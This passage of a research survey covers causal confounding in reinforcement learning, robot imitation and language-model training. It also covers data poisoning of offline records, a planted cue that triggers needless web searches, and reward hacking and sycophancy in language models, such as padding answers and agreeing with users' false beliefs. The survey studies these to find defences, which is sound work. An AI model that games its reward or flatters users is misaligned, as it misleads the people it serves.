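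Every baseline was a version of DQN. The most informative additions would be conservative Q-learning and plain imitation, in which the learner takes whichever action the demonstrator took most often in similar states. Imitation could explain much of the result even if the learner beats the demonstrator, because always taking the most common action avoids the demonstrator's occasional mistakes. Running the same methods without masks would show how much of the advantage depends on hidden information.

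### Upper bounds as a guide to exploration

A loose bound does less harm if the agent uses it only to decide where to explore. In potential-based reward shaping, each state gets a number φ(s), called its potential, and the agent trains on the reward

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and a penalty of about the same size for moving back. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The best policy is therefore the same whatever the potentials are, and badly chosen potentials only slow learning.

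*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the causal upper bound on a state's value as that state's potential. With records from several demonstrators, it uses the lowest of the upper bounds, since each is valid. The paper's example is a walking robot that can be stable or unstable. The demonstrators sense the step size that the ground requires, but the learner does not.

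| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True optimal values | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Records of a competent demonstrator, taken at face value | 10 | 10 |
| Records of an incompetent demonstrator, taken at face value | −23 | −42 |
| Causal upper bound from both sets of records | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The causal bounds are far too high, but the difference between them is exactly right, and shaping depends only on differences. Shaping rewards computed from the incompetent demonstrator's records at face value would penalise the robot for becoming stable.

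The method also helped in small grid worlds with lava and a hidden wind. One demonstrator took a short route past the lava, but moved only when the wind was still. Potentials taken directly from the records drew the learner onto that route, where the wind kept blowing it into the lava. With causal bounds, the learner quickly found the safe route. In a grid without lava, where the hidden wind mattered little, the causal bounds did no better than the ordinary ones.

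In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) adapted the idea to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. Any exact action has probability zero, so they replaced P(a|s) with a probability density, which can be greater than 1. They also searched for the best next state only near the current one. With these changes, the potential is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also holds only approximately, because the published settings use a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term and 0.99 elsewhere.

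They created 18 test conditions by hiding some of the robot's measurements from the learner but not from the demonstrators. The learning algorithm was SAC, and the table gives each method's score relative to SAC without shaping.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with conservative Q-values | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping with causal bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |
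| SAC with memory, without shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |

Conservative Q-values made learning worse, which fits the view that caution about rare actions doesn't remove confounding. Causal shaping helped most on Hopper with the thigh joint angle hidden, where it raised the return from 1,450 to 2,762. When the experimenters hid the angles of the torso and all the joints, shaping made no difference (305 compared with 304).

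Memory gave much larger gains than causal shaping in some conditions and failed in others. On HalfCheetah with one angle hidden, SAC with memory scored 7,957, compared with 2,055 for causal shaping. On Ant with the forward speed hidden, SAC with memory scored 994, compared with 3,389 for causal shaping. An agent with memory can sometimes work out a hidden measurement from earlier ones, and then it does not need bounds. Juliani and colleagues did not test memory and causal shaping together.

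### Records with false entries

Every entry in a confounded record may be true, in that the player did choose action 1 and the machine did pay. Other records contain false entries, because of a fault or because an attacker has poisoned the data. Causal bounds don't protect against such entries, because they rely on the recorded frequencies being correct.

Suppose an attacker can rewrite 10 of 100 rounds of the coin game. The attacker changes the 5 losses with action 1 into wins, then changes 5 rounds with action 0 into wins with action 1. The records now contain 55 wins with action 1, so the computed lower bound is 0.55, above the true value of 0.5.

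In this simple case, the fix is to widen the range by the share of entries an attacker could have changed. Subtracting 0.10 from the lower bound gives 0.45, which is valid again. Over a long sequence of decisions, such corrections would add up and further widen bounds that are already loose.

Most research on corrupted records assumes a similar limit. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an attacker who can read the whole dataset and change up to a fraction ε of it in any way. Its theory also requires good coverage, meaning the data must include enough of the behaviour the learner is supposed to find.

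*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) corrupts 30% of the entries in standard robot datasets. The attack on observations replaces a recorded state with a nearby false one that makes the recorded action look as bad as possible. The defence trains the network towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on the training error, on the theory that such a network depends less on individual bad entries.

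A different defence uses a small set of records that someone has checked. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish the checked records from the rest, then gives more weight to records that resemble the checked ones. The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker altered the data, but does need a source of records that the attacker could not reach.

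In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) study agents that train on corrupted records and then keep learning by acting. They found that corruption gives the policy a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes its exploration inefficient. Their method, RPEX, counteracts this with inverse probability weighting. It outperformed earlier methods on the same robot datasets with corrupted states, actions, rewards or dynamics.

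Statisticians often use inverse probability weighting to remove confounding, but RPEX uses it to control the heavy tails, without modelling any hidden cause. These defences rely on weighting, smoother training or trusted data, so their results don't show that causal structure helps against poisoning. A causal model might expose an altered entry that breaks a known mechanism, such as a car whose position changes while its speed is zero, but it would not expose a forged entry describing something that could have happened, such as a win in the coin game.

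## Causal confusion in robot policies trained from demonstrations

Most robot policies learn by imitation, without a reward. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation. Such a policy can depend on spurious features, just as one trained with rewards can. A few trials with a reward can show which features are spurious.

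### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies trained on the same recordings. The first is given a view of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, while the second is given only the road. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is already on.

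Suppose the driver brakes for 10 steps in a row out of every 100, and the light shows whether the driver braked one step earlier. A policy that brakes only when the light is on misses the first step of braking and brakes for one step too long, so it is right 98% of the time. But when the policy drives, the light depends on the policy's own actions. The light is off at the start, so the car never brakes.

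The graph resembles the one for brightness and traffic:

brake light ← previous step → pedestrian in view → braking

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that in causal confusion the imitator sees everything the expert sees, but doesn't know which inputs the expert responded to. The demonstrations therefore have no hidden confounder. The spurious correlation comes from the expert's behaviour, much as policy confounding comes from the agent's.

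De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that also received the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4). In their own tests, they added the previous action to the observation. In Pong, it appeared as a small number on the screen, and the policy that saw the number had a lower prediction error but also a lower score than the one that didn't.

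### Choosing a causal graph by trial

Their remedy searches for the inputs that the expert actually used. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible graphs, since each input either affects the expert's action or doesn't. A list G of ones and zeros represents each graph. The method has two stages:

1. Train a single network on the demonstrations, drawing a new G at random each time. The network receives G and only those inputs that G marks with a 1, so it learns a policy for every graph at once.
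2. Run the policy for one graph for an episode, record the return, and repeat with other graphs. A linear regression estimates how much each input adds to the return, and later trials favour graphs with helpful inputs.

Suppose the policy has two possible inputs, the light and the view of the pedestrian, and earns 0 with neither, 0 with the light alone, 10 with the pedestrian alone and 2 with both. On average, including the pedestrian adds 6 and including the light subtracts 4, so the method keeps only the pedestrian. With 30 inputs there are about a billion graphs, but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant. However, it can miss an input that helps only in combination with another.

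If the trials return no reward, the learner can run a mixture of the candidate policies to collect states. It then queries the expert for actions in the states where the policies disagree most, and keeps the graph whose policy best matches those actions.

On two simple control tasks, the reward and expert-query versions both found the true causes. The reward version needed only tens of episodes, while another imitation method needed about 1,500 on one of the tasks. On three Atari games, the reward version recovered much of the lost score, but expert queries didn't help. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with an expert is a poor substitute for reward.

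The method also needs each input to represent one thing. For the games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. When the experimenters mixed together the inputs of one control task, the return after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid using rewards or expert queries by varying the state in which each demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never removes an input that affects the expert. They tested it on CartPole and a simple robot arm.

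### Demonstrators who see more than the robot

Imitation is harder when the expert also uses information that the robot lacks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulate a four-legged robot in a windy maze. The expert knows which way its body faces, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects whether the robot reaches the goal:

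turning ← orientation → compass ← wind → reaching the goal

Two arrows point into the compass, which makes it a collider on this path. A policy that conditions on the compass therefore opens the path, just as conditioning on the witness's report did in Pearl's two-coin example. As a result, the policy steers into walls when the wind changes.

Tagor and colleagues start from a causal diagram and use an extension of the back-door criterion to choose inputs for each action that block every non-causal path to the outcome, which excludes the compass. Because an episode can last more than a thousand steps, they solve the problem for a short window and reuse the answer, assuming that causes act only over a few steps and in the same way throughout. The robot then learns with a standard method such as SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's steps and 0 for each of the robot's own.

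Averaged over all tasks, Causal SQIL achieved 91% of the expert's success rate. Plain behavioural cloning achieved 74% with the selected inputs and 6% with all available inputs, so most of the gain came from choosing which inputs to leave out. But the method needs a correct causal diagram, and the experimenters had built these environments.

### Shortcuts in generalist robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It usually starts from a model trained on web images and text, then learns from robot demonstrations. Researchers hoped that enough demonstrations would teach it to carry out new instructions in new places.

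In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three generalist policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of their training data. That data, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million episodes, but it combines many smaller datasets that each have little variety and hardly overlap. The background or camera angle can therefore reveal the task.

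Xing and colleagues measure this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the score is 1. With eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks in each, C is 12 and the score falls to 0.25. The viewpoint still reveals which eight tasks are possible, so variety alone dilutes the shortcut without removing it.

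A second formula gives an upper limit that reaches zero once both datasets contain the same viewpoints and tasks. The formula appears to need a further assumption about how often each viewpoint and task occurs. Suppose 95% of episodes in one dataset use camera A and, independently, 95% show task A, while the other dataset has the reverse proportions. The camera then still matches the task in about 90% of all episodes.

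The experiments support the practical advice to connect the datasets. Xing and colleagues trained π0, a widely used VLA, on demonstrations of two instructions, each filmed from its own camera position. When the positions were swapped, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75%. In a simulated test with another model, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten reduced success to zero, because each task had its own viewpoint.

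### Scenes that override instructions

A policy loses little in training by ignoring the instruction if the scene already gives it away. *APT* (2026) states this as a bound:

H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction) ≤ H(instruction | image)

H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. If a scene comes with one instruction in 99% of its demonstrations and another in 1%, the right-hand side is only 0.08 bits.

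Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The average success rate fell only from 97% to 69% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 97% to 52% for π0.5, a successor to π0. Where all the tasks shared one scene, both models succeeded only about 10% of the time. *LangForce* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them.

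A policy that scores well without instructions could still follow them when the scene doesn't make the task clear, so such scores are mainly evidence of a weak benchmark. Fang and colleagues therefore instructed the robots to do a different, feasible task in each familiar scene. π0.5 completed the new task in 13% of trials and the old task in 61%. In one group of tests, removing the old task's object raised the average success rate of three models from 20% to 40%.

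A word can also act as a shortcut. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" triggered a learned downward movement regardless of where the red object was. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) finds that current models, including some built to follow instructions better, don't clearly obey instructions about how to perform a task.

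### Contrastive decoding

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) tries to correct a trained policy without changing its weights:

1. A person or an object detector marks the target object in the first image, and a tracking program follows it from then on.
2. Another program paints the object out of a copy of each image.
3. The policy computes action probabilities p from the original image and p̂ from the copy.
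4. The robot draws its action from a new distribution, proportional to p · (p/p̂)^α.

Suppose a can is on the right, but in training it was usually on the left. The policy assigns a probability of 60% to reaching left and 40% to reaching right. When the can is painted out, it assigns 80% to left and 20% to right. If α is 1, the new weights are 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 for left and 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8 for right, so the robot reaches right with a probability of 64%. If α is 0.2, the best setting for π0, the robot is still more likely to reach left, with a probability of 55%.

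When a policy outputs an action without probabilities, the method draws 24 actions and estimates a distribution from them, treating each dimension of the movement as independent.

The table gives success rates in simulation before and after the correction, with automatic object detection. Octo is another generalist policy.

| Task | OpenVLA | Octo | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 18.0% → 45.3% | 29.3% → 50.7% | 84.0% → 88.0% |
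| Put an apple in a drawer | 0.0% → 0.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 27.3% |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 0.0% → 4.7% | 12.0% → 20.7% | 58.0% → 59.7% |
| Stack cubes | 3.7% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 3.7% | 68.7% → 77.0% |
| Average of nine tasks | 16.8% → 25.3% | 13.8% → 17.9% | 63.9% → 69.6% |

The paper's headline gains of 50.6%, 29.7% and 8.9% are relative to these low starting points. It also reports an average gain of 108% on a real robot. That average includes cube stacking, where successes rose from one to two in 20 trials. The robot took 24% longer per task.

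### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues remove the instruction instead of the object. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, works directly on the movements:

1. The policy computes an action a₁ from the image and the instruction.
2. The same policy with a blank instruction, or a separate model trained on images alone, computes an action a₀.
3. The robot performs a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

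Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary action, and a larger value exaggerates the instruction's influence. If the image alone would move the gripper 10 cm to the left and adding the instruction reduces this to 2 cm, then ω = 1.5 moves it 2 cm to the right. With ω = 3 it would move 14 cm to the right, perhaps well past the object. Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made the movements less accurate.

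Guidance with a separate image-only model raised π0.5's success on the changed instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. π0.5's rate of performing the old task fell much more, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so guidance often stopped the wrong behaviour without producing the right one.

On a real robot, the average success rate rose by 17.2 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations of each less familiar task. The table shows successes in ten trials, without and with guidance.

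| Task | No demonstrations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the left cup | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 8 |
| Pick up the right cup | 0 → 0 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 5 |
| Put the cup on the plate | 3 → 8 | 2 → 7 | 8 → 9 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 → 0 | 2 → 6 | 8 → 8 |

Guidance helped most when the robot had some ability to do the task but seldom used it. It can't add a skill the robot lacks. The separate model also nearly doubles the memory needed, and computing each set of movements takes 133 milliseconds instead of 80.

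### Which methods use a causal model

De Haan and colleagues search for a causal graph, while Tagor and colleagues need someone to supply one. Contrastive decoding and counterfactual action guidance compare the policy's outputs with and without part of the input and amplify the difference. Neither uses a causal model, although the word "counterfactual" may suggest one.

That comparison measures the causal effect of the removed input on the policy's output, but it doesn't show whether the input should have that effect. If an engineer painted out the brake light and applied the same formula, the car would depend on the light even more. The designer has to know in advance that the policy should depend on the target object or the instruction. Contrastive decoding could also weaken a policy's response to an obstacle that stays in both images, even though the obstacle affects the right action.

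### Changing the training instead

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on a real robot that had to put a named object in a named container. Ordinary training of π0.5 gave 42% success, doubling the demonstrations gave 48%, and a form of guidance at run time gave 46%. Their own changes to the training data gave 84%. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, wrote more detailed instructions, and added random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

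The failed attempts address a problem similar to the brake-light one. In successful demonstrations the robot always lifts after closing its gripper, so a policy can learn to lift without checking whether the gripper holds anything. The ordinary policy lifted after 82% of empty grasps, and the retrained one after 24%.

The training data only partly explain whether a policy learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle. When the angle and the instruction conflicted, π0 performed the task associated with the angle in 99% of trials, while a smaller model, SmolVLA, never did. Though SmolVLA avoided this shortcut, it completed the instructed task in only 10% of those trials.

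Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from the visual features while training the visual part of the policy to make that classifier fail, much as MISA does with environments. π0's success in the conflicting trials rose from 0% to 48%, and it no longer followed the angle. With π0.5, one of three training runs kept the shortcut, and average success under familiar conditions fell from 66% to 45%. The method needs task labels, and they tested it only with pairs of tasks.

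## Cue-driven tool calls and causal reward models in language-model training

A language model that can call tools, such as web search or a Python interpreter, has to learn when each one is useful. If it learns this by reinforcement learning, an irrelevant feature of the training questions may reveal the right tool, much as the camera angle revealed the task to some robot policies.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted a spurious cue in an agent's training data. The data had 500 factual questions, which usually need a web search, and 500 mathematics questions from the DeepMath dataset, for which Python is more useful. In one training run, every factual question began with the line "Source: WEB_INDEX_742" and no mathematics question did. The line has no bearing on whether a question needs a search, but when it appeared on mathematics questions in the test, the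 trained agent often searched the web.

### The definition and the paired test

Let x be a question, a the irrelevant tag and T a tool. Yang and colleagues say that a policy has a spurious correlation between the tag and the tool if two conditions hold:

π(T | x, a) ≫ π(T | x)  
P(correct | x, T) ≤ P(correct | x, any other choice)

The first condition means that adding the tag makes the agent much more likely to call the tool. The second means that the tool doesn't improve the agent's chance of answering correctly, though the call doesn't have to do harm.

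To measure the effect, they gave the agent each test question twice, once with the tag and once without, and compared how often it called the tool. Only the tag changes, so the difference is its causal effect on the agent's choice. Suau and colleagues tested their maze agent in a similar way, by changing only the colour of the signal, and neither test needs a causal graph.

The table shows how often the agent searched the web on mathematics questions, without and then with the tag. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that did not appear in training.

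| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The web index line | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| An instruction to put the final answer between markers | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| The label "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points. Agents trained on the same questions without tags searched on at most 3.9% of tagged mathematics questions, so the tags had little effect until training paired them with factual questions.

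### Why answer accuracy can miss the fault

The agent trained with the web index line answered 84.4% of GSM8K questions correctly without the line and 83.0% with it. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would see a 1.4-point drop and could easily miss the 39-point rise in searches, because the agent can search, ignore the results and still work out the answer.

Training also doesn't account for pointless searches, because the score depends only on the final answer. The algorithm, GRPO, samples eight attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are correct, they score the same, and nothing discourages the ones that included a pointless search.

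The fault sometimes makes answers less accurate. The agent's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 81.6% when the instruction about markers was added, while the untrained model lost only one point. The agent searched on 9.5% of those questions, so the searches can't explain the whole 11.8-point drop. The instruction may also have triggered other habits the agent had learned on factual questions.

### Why the shortcut formed for only one tool

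In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues put tags that suggest programming, such as the first line of a Python script, on the mathematics training questions and then tested the agent on factual ones. Two of the three tags changed its use of Python on the main factual test by less than one point. The third raised it by 5.2 points, but also raised it by 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags.

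They argue that a shortcut needs a tool the agent has learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. As searching began to help, training made the agent more likely to search on questions that resembled those where searching had succeeded, all of which had the tag. Python calls brought no such improvement, so the agent didn't develop a growing habit of calling Python that a tag could trigger.

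The experimenters swapped the tags to test whether the programming tags were simply weaker cues. Search-like tags on mathematics questions still produced no shortcut to Python, which supports the first explanation. However, programming tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well, so the tag's meaning matters too. The model probably already associated words like "web index" with searching, and training strengthened the association.

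Yang and colleagues call the first factor "task competence", but the untrained model already solved about 90% of GSM8K questions, so in mathematics it lacked improvement during training rather than competence. The experiment also covers only two tools and one fairly small model, with 30 training steps and a single run for each condition, so other differences between searching and programming could explain the results.

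The shortcut also weakened as the marker instruction became a less reliable sign of a factual question. The instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when all the questions containing it were factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and by zero when 70% were. Each level was run only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Still, a designer who knows about a marker instruction could probably prevent the shortcut by also adding it to some mathematics questions.

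### A penalty for unnecessary calls

The remedy in *Spurious Tool Use* doesn't require the designer to know about the tag. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges each tool call from the question, the tool and what the agent typed into it. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. The reward becomes

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

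A correct answer with one needless search therefore earns 0.5, and one with two needless searches earns nothing.

After training with this penalty, the tags raised searches on mathematics questions by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on tagged questions was also higher than without the penalty. The method directly supervises the decision to call a tool and learns no causal graph. It relies on the judge to determine which calls are necessary.

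The published results for the penalised agents cover only mathematics questions, for which the right policy is never to search. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well on them. This is a real possibility because the training data contained no tagged mathematics questions, so the penalty could not directly teach the agent to ignore the tag on them. Testing the penalised agents on factual questions would show whether they still search when they need to.

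### Spurious features in the reward

In the tool experiment, the agent learned a bad habit even though the reward correctly identified right answers. For tasks such as counselling or creative writing, no program can check the answer, and the reward itself may depend on spurious features.

Developers often handle these tasks with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first answer is

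P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. The language model then trains to earn high scores. If people tended to prefer longer answers in the training data, the reward model may give points for length, and the language model learns to pad its answers. Raising the score without improving the answer is called reward hacking.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to counsel patients and another to write stories. The counselling model's reward kept rising, but its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.37. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Nearly all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

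Flattery can spread in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it otherwise, and that agreeing scores one point more than correcting. After training, the model will agree 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3.

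They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. When they sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of samples made agreement more common on that 30–40% and less common on the rest.

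### A reward model with two parts

A different team, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tried to keep spurious features away from the score. Their reward model, CausalRM, works as follows:

1. A language model turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder converts h into two shorter lists: z_c, which should hold the causal features, and z_n, which should hold the rest.
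3. A reward head computes the score from z_c alone.
4. A decoder reconstructs h from both lists, which discourages the encoder from throwing information away.
5. An adversary tries to predict from z_n which answer people preferred, and the encoder trains to make it fail.

The encoder's training loss is

L = L_pref + 0.001 · (K_c + K_n + L_rec) − 0.05 · L_adv

L_pref is the error in predicting people's preferences from z_c, and L_rec is the reconstruction error. K_c and K_n limit how much information each list carries. L_adv is the adversary's error, which has a minus sign because the encoder is trained to make it large.

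The comparison included InfoRM, which compresses h into one short list without splitting it; GoalRM, which learns features that distinguish good answers from bad ones; and a standard reward model. In the table, "Ranking" is how often the reward model gave the better answer the higher score. "After training" is how often a language model trained with that reward model solved mathematics problems. Each cell gives the result on familiar datasets, then on new ones.

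| Reward model | Ranking, mathematics | Ranking, dialogue | After training, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9%, 83.0% | 70.6%, 59.7% | 67.8%, 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%, 82.5% | 70.8%, 59.8% | 48.0%, 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%, 82.2% | 71.1%, 60.7% | 72.5%, 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%, 85.6% | 72.3%, 62.3% | 74.0%, 89.6% |

CausalRM did best in every column, but the language model trained with it scored only 1.1 to 1.5 points higher than the one trained with GoalRM, which isn't presented as a causal method. InfoRM's language model did badly because it often didn't use the required final-answer format.

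The gains were larger in tests of particular spurious features. In one, the experimenters added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, but to both at equal rates in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, ranking accuracy on familiar dialogue data fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. Compression alone therefore seems to provide most of the protection, and splitting the features adds a little more.

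The ablations support this. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy in the phrase test from 70.6% to 67.3%, while removing both information limits lowered it to 46.0%. But removing the adversary also made scores vary much more with answer length, raising the standard deviation of the average score across lengths from 0.03 to 0.13. The full CausalRM's scores varied less with length than those of two methods that target length specifically.

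Yang and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of mathematics solutions that differed only in the final answer. When the change made a correct answer wrong, CausalRM lowered the solution's score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model.

### Predictive features and causal features

The training loss sorts features by whether they predict people's preferences, and a spurious feature can predict them too. Suppose people usually preferred longer answers. Length then helps the adversary predict preferences, so training pushes the encoder to remove it from z_n. But the decoder needs length to reconstruct h, so training also pushes the encoder to put it in z_c, where it can affect the score.

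The added phrase should have caused this problem. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right in 80% of the altered training pairs, which is better than any of these reward models did on ordinary dialogue. It is encouraging that CausalRM mostly ignored the phrase, but its training loss doesn't explain why.

Yang and colleagues prove that the causal features can be recovered up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and that the learned features have the same distribution in all of them. These assumptions are close to the conditions for learning invariant features. However, CausalRM's training loss doesn't use environments or enforce the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its z_c is causal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge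 that recovering true causes from recorded preferences alone remains an open problem in general.

### Crome, which asks a language model for the causes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses a language model to select the features to treat as causal. The language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. This gives a new training pair with a known preference. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) therefore classes Crome among the methods that strengthen causal features.

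Crome also adds pairs of answers that should get equal scores. For example, a long, accurate answer and a short, wrong answer about why the sky is blue are both useless as replies to a question about boiling an egg, so the reward model has to score them equally. This teaches it not to reward length alone, and nobody has to identify length as a problem in advance.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best version of Crome ranked 87.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, and 81.2% for ordinary training. The largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, from 74.7% to 87.1%. In a version that scores each answer separately, however, Crome got 65.8% of the difficult chat questions right, while RRM got 69.2%.

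Crome's accuracy still fell by about 20%, and RRM's by about 22%, when the test paraphrased the inputs or changed them in other ways that kept their meaning.

The theory behind Crome assumes that an edit changes one causal quality perfectly and that causal qualities never affect spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues point out that making an answer clearer can also change its length, which breaks the second assumption. The tied pairs are partly meant to deal with such cases. The method also depends on the language model's criteria for quality. If those include a confident tone, Crome will train the reward model to score confident answers higher.

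### What could justify calling a feature causal

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives two sets of conditions for recovering the right features. The first requires a recorded stand-in for the spurious feature, such as answer length. If the stand-in varies enough, the method can recover the features that are independent of it. Like MISA, the method can remove too much. For example, if complete answers tend to be longer, it would discard completeness.

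The second set of conditions requires several people to rate the answers. Each person's rating may depend on different features, and the method keeps only those that everyone uses. If one person values accuracy, clarity and length, and another values accuracy, clarity and politeness, the method keeps accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues point out that this works only if no spurious feature influences everyone, because nothing would distinguish such a feature from a causal one.

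They tested only the first approach, on small models. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" accompanied the preferred answer in the training data, and they weakened this link to varying degrees in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model ranked 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 47% for an ordinary one.

Preference data can also contain hidden confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe medical experts who ask about specialised topics and prefer answers full of jargon. If the data don't record who is an expert, a reward model may learn to score jargon highly on those topics, even when a worried patient asks the same question. Assigning prompts at random, instead of letting people write their own, would remove the correlation between expertise and topic. As with brightness and traffic, randomisation would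 not help if two features always occurred together, such as a professional topic and a formal tone.

Flattery poses a different problem because it may cause people to prefer an answer. Shapira and colleagues treat it as a feature of people's preferences, not a mistake in the reward model. On that view, a method that perfectly identified the causes of people's choices would still reward flattery, so excluding it requires a separate decision about what the reward should measure. Their proposed correction subtracts points for agreeing with a false belief, using the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. In the example where agreement scores one point more, that penalty is one point. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and someone has to identify the false beliefs.

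Baldo and colleagues also use penalties, but add them as problems appear. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and can propose a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge model then applies the penalties to every new answer. The counselling model finished at 3.80 on the outside benchmark, compared with 3.37 without penalties. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not stop reward hacking. A penalty works only after a person or model has noticed the problem. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty explicitly targeted them.

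## The theorem that agents robust to many shifts must encode a causal model

Most of the methods so far give an agent causal knowledge, or try to make it learn some, in the hope that it will become more robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead assume that an agent is already robust and ask what it must know. They prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent always acts optimally, the model is exact.

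### Regret and the decision setting

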